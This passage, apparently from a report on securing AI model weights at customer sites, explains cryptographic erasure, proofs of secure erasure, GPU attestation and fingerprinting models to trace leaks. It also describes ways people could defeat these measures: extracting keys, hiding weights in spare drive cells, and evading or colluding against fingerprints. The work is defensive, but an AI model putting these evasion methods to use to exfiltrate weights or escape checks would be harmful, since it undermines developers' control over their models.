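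Model weights can meet the condition that data be encrypted before it is stored, since the developer encrypts them before delivery. But if even one test during installation writes unencrypted weights to a drive, destroying the key would not erase that copy.

The condition about copies of the key is harder to meet. In the bank example, copies of the model key might be in the virtual machine's memory, the on-site key store, that store's backup and the developer's own records. If the developer used the same key for all its customers, it could not destroy the key when the bank left, because the others would still need it. Anyone who obtained the key from another site could then read the bank's old files. Cryptographic erasure therefore requires a separate key for each site, although separate keys do little to prevent theft.

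Self-encrypting drives offer a second layer, with a key the drive creates and can destroy on command, but the developer must trust the drive's maker. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) found that several popular drives did not properly protect this key, and that one drive could leave an old unprotected copy in storage cells it no longer used. It makes sense to use both layers, because an attacker would then need both keys.

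An engineer at the customer might already have extracted the 32-byte model key, for example with the TEE.fail attack. The broker could then destroy every copy it knew about and issue a certificate in good faith, but the engineer could still unlock the files. A developer that has reason to suspect this should also insist on the physical destruction of the drives.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A certificate is only a statement by whoever did the erasing. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to test the device itself. They wanted to make sure small devices, such as wireless sensors, contained no malicious software before installing new code.

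The method uses the fact that memory is finite. Suppose a device has room for *n* bits. The verifier sends it *n* random bits and asks for them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns them all correctly must have used its whole memory to store them and has no room for anything old. If it secretly kept *b* bits of old data, it would have to guess *b* of the random ones, and its chance of success would be at most

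2⁻ᵇ

Keeping even 128 bits would leave it a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

Returning all the data doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short checksum instead. The device calculates the checksum with a secret key, which is the last part of the random data to arrive. It therefore can't process and discard the data as it arrives, and still has to store everything until the end.

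The method is attractive for AI servers because it doesn't rely on a secret inside the chip. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a signed statement that the memory is empty, but still needs room to store the random data.

### A worked example: 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory

A server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs has about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory. A verifier could fill it in about two minutes over a 100-gigabit connection, or about three hours over a 1-gigabit one. But the server has other places that could hold the weights while the verifier tests its GPUs. The example below uses the six data drives of Google's certified server and assumed sizes for the rest.

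| Storage | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |
| Main memory | 2.0 TB | 4.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Network cards and management controller | 0.2 TB | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Two system drives | 3.8 TB | 8.4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Six data drives | 92.2 TB | 8.5 days | 2 hours |
| Total | 99.6 TB | 9.2 days | 2.2 hours |

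The GPUs account for only 1.4 percent of the total. The verifier also has to fill everything at the same time, because otherwise the server could move the weights to a drive while the verifier tested the GPUs, then move them back to the GPUs while the verifier tested the drive.

Even this would miss the drives' hidden spare cells. If the six data drives had 7 percent more cells than they reported, the verifier could not fill about 6.5 terabytes, enough for several copies of a large model. Removing and shredding all the drives makes more sense and leaves only 3.6 terabytes to test, which takes about five minutes on the faster connection.

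The test is also much better at ruling out hidden weights than a hidden key, because a 256-bit model key would fit in any 32 bytes the verifier overlooked. Perito and Tsudik put the program that answers the verifier in read-only memory, so it takes up no writable space. But an AI server runs far more software than a sensor, and its processors and cards contain many small stores for settings and firmware.

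The verifier also has to know how much memory the server really has and prevent other computers from helping it. Otherwise, the customer could install larger memory modules and keep the weights in the extra space, or keep the weights on the server while a second computer stores the random data and calculates the checksum. A verifier that trusts neither the customer's parts list nor its wiring would have to send an inspector, who could clear the ordinary memory without any protocol by unplugging the server for ten minutes.

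### Newer work on wiping and checking memory

Later research has tried to relax these requirements. Karvelas and Kiayias, in *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2014), replaced most of the random data with a calculation that needs a lot of memory. The verifier can then send a short starting value instead of terabytes. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with Relaxed Isolation Requirements* (Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) deals with outside help by timing the answers to a series of quick questions. A distant computer can't answer fast enough because the signal takes too long to travel. On a customer's premises, however, the helping computer could be in the next rack, where the delay is very small.

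For AI chips, the closest work is *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), which checks the software on an NVIDIA A100 GPU without using a secret built into the chip. The GPU must calculate a checksum over the checking program within a strict time limit. The calculation keeps the chip so busy that extra instructions to hide altered code would make the answer late. SAGE proves which program is running. It does not prove that the GPU's memory is empty, but a verified program could then overwrite that memory. The time limit has to be set for the exact chip, and a customer who could run the GPU faster than normal might gain enough time to cheat.

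A developer could also use the GPU's confidential mode and have an attested program wipe the memory and sign a report. This is easier to deploy, but the report is only as trustworthy as the attestation keys. SAGE and the proofs of erasure are therefore most useful as a second check when the developer suspects that someone has stolen a key.

### Why an empty server says nothing about last week

Suppose the bank's engineer copies the weights to a portable drive on Monday and puts the drive in a drawer. On Friday, the developer's inspector watches the server pass a test. The server's answers depend only on what is in its memory on Friday, so even a perfect test cannot reveal the copy.

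Shredding a drive or taking the server back also leaves open whether other copies exist. To argue that none do, the developer needs evidence from the whole time the weights were on site, starting on the day of delivery. It could use the broker's record of every machine that received the key, a list of every drive that entered or left the room, camera footage and network logs. Each of these records can have gaps, and the customer keeps most of them, but they concern the period when copying was possible.

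### Tracing a copy that turns up

If a suspected copy appears, the developer will want to know whether it is the same model and who leaked it. *REEF* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can answer the first question by feeding the same inputs to both models and comparing the patterns of numbers inside them. The patterns stay similar even after someone has retrained the copy or removed some of its weights. But the developer needs the suspected copy's weights to make this comparison, and the result doesn't identify the leaker if every customer received the same file.

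To trace the leaker, the developer has to give each customer a slightly different model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained models to give a specific unusual reply to a secret prompt, and the behavior persisted after later training on other data. The developer can test for this fingerprint by sending the model secret prompts, without seeing its weights. If an unrelated model had a 1 percent chance of giving each expected reply, it would give five out of five by chance only once in 10 billion tests.

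*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) reports adding 24,576 fingerprints to a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming its performance. That would be enough to give each of 200 customers its own set of about 120 secret prompts. But the developer would have to make, test and approve 200 versions of the model, and the key broker would have to recognise each of them.

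A thief who expects fingerprints can try to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues showed that a host who interferes with the model's answers could evade all ten recent schemes they tested while keeping the model useful. Two customers who had each extracted their weights could also compare the files and alter the places where they differ. In the 1990s, Boneh and Shaw designed codes that can still identify at least one member of a small group that does this, but larger groups require much longer codes.

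A fingerprint is therefore more likely to catch a careless leaker, like the one who posted Mistral's model, than a government that studies the file first. If the developer changes the fingerprints with each update, a copy with May's fingerprints must come from a version installed in May or later, so investigators know which logs to read. The developer can run the test only on a copy it has found, and a match identifies the site but not the culprit, who might be the bank's engineer, a visiting technician or a burglar.
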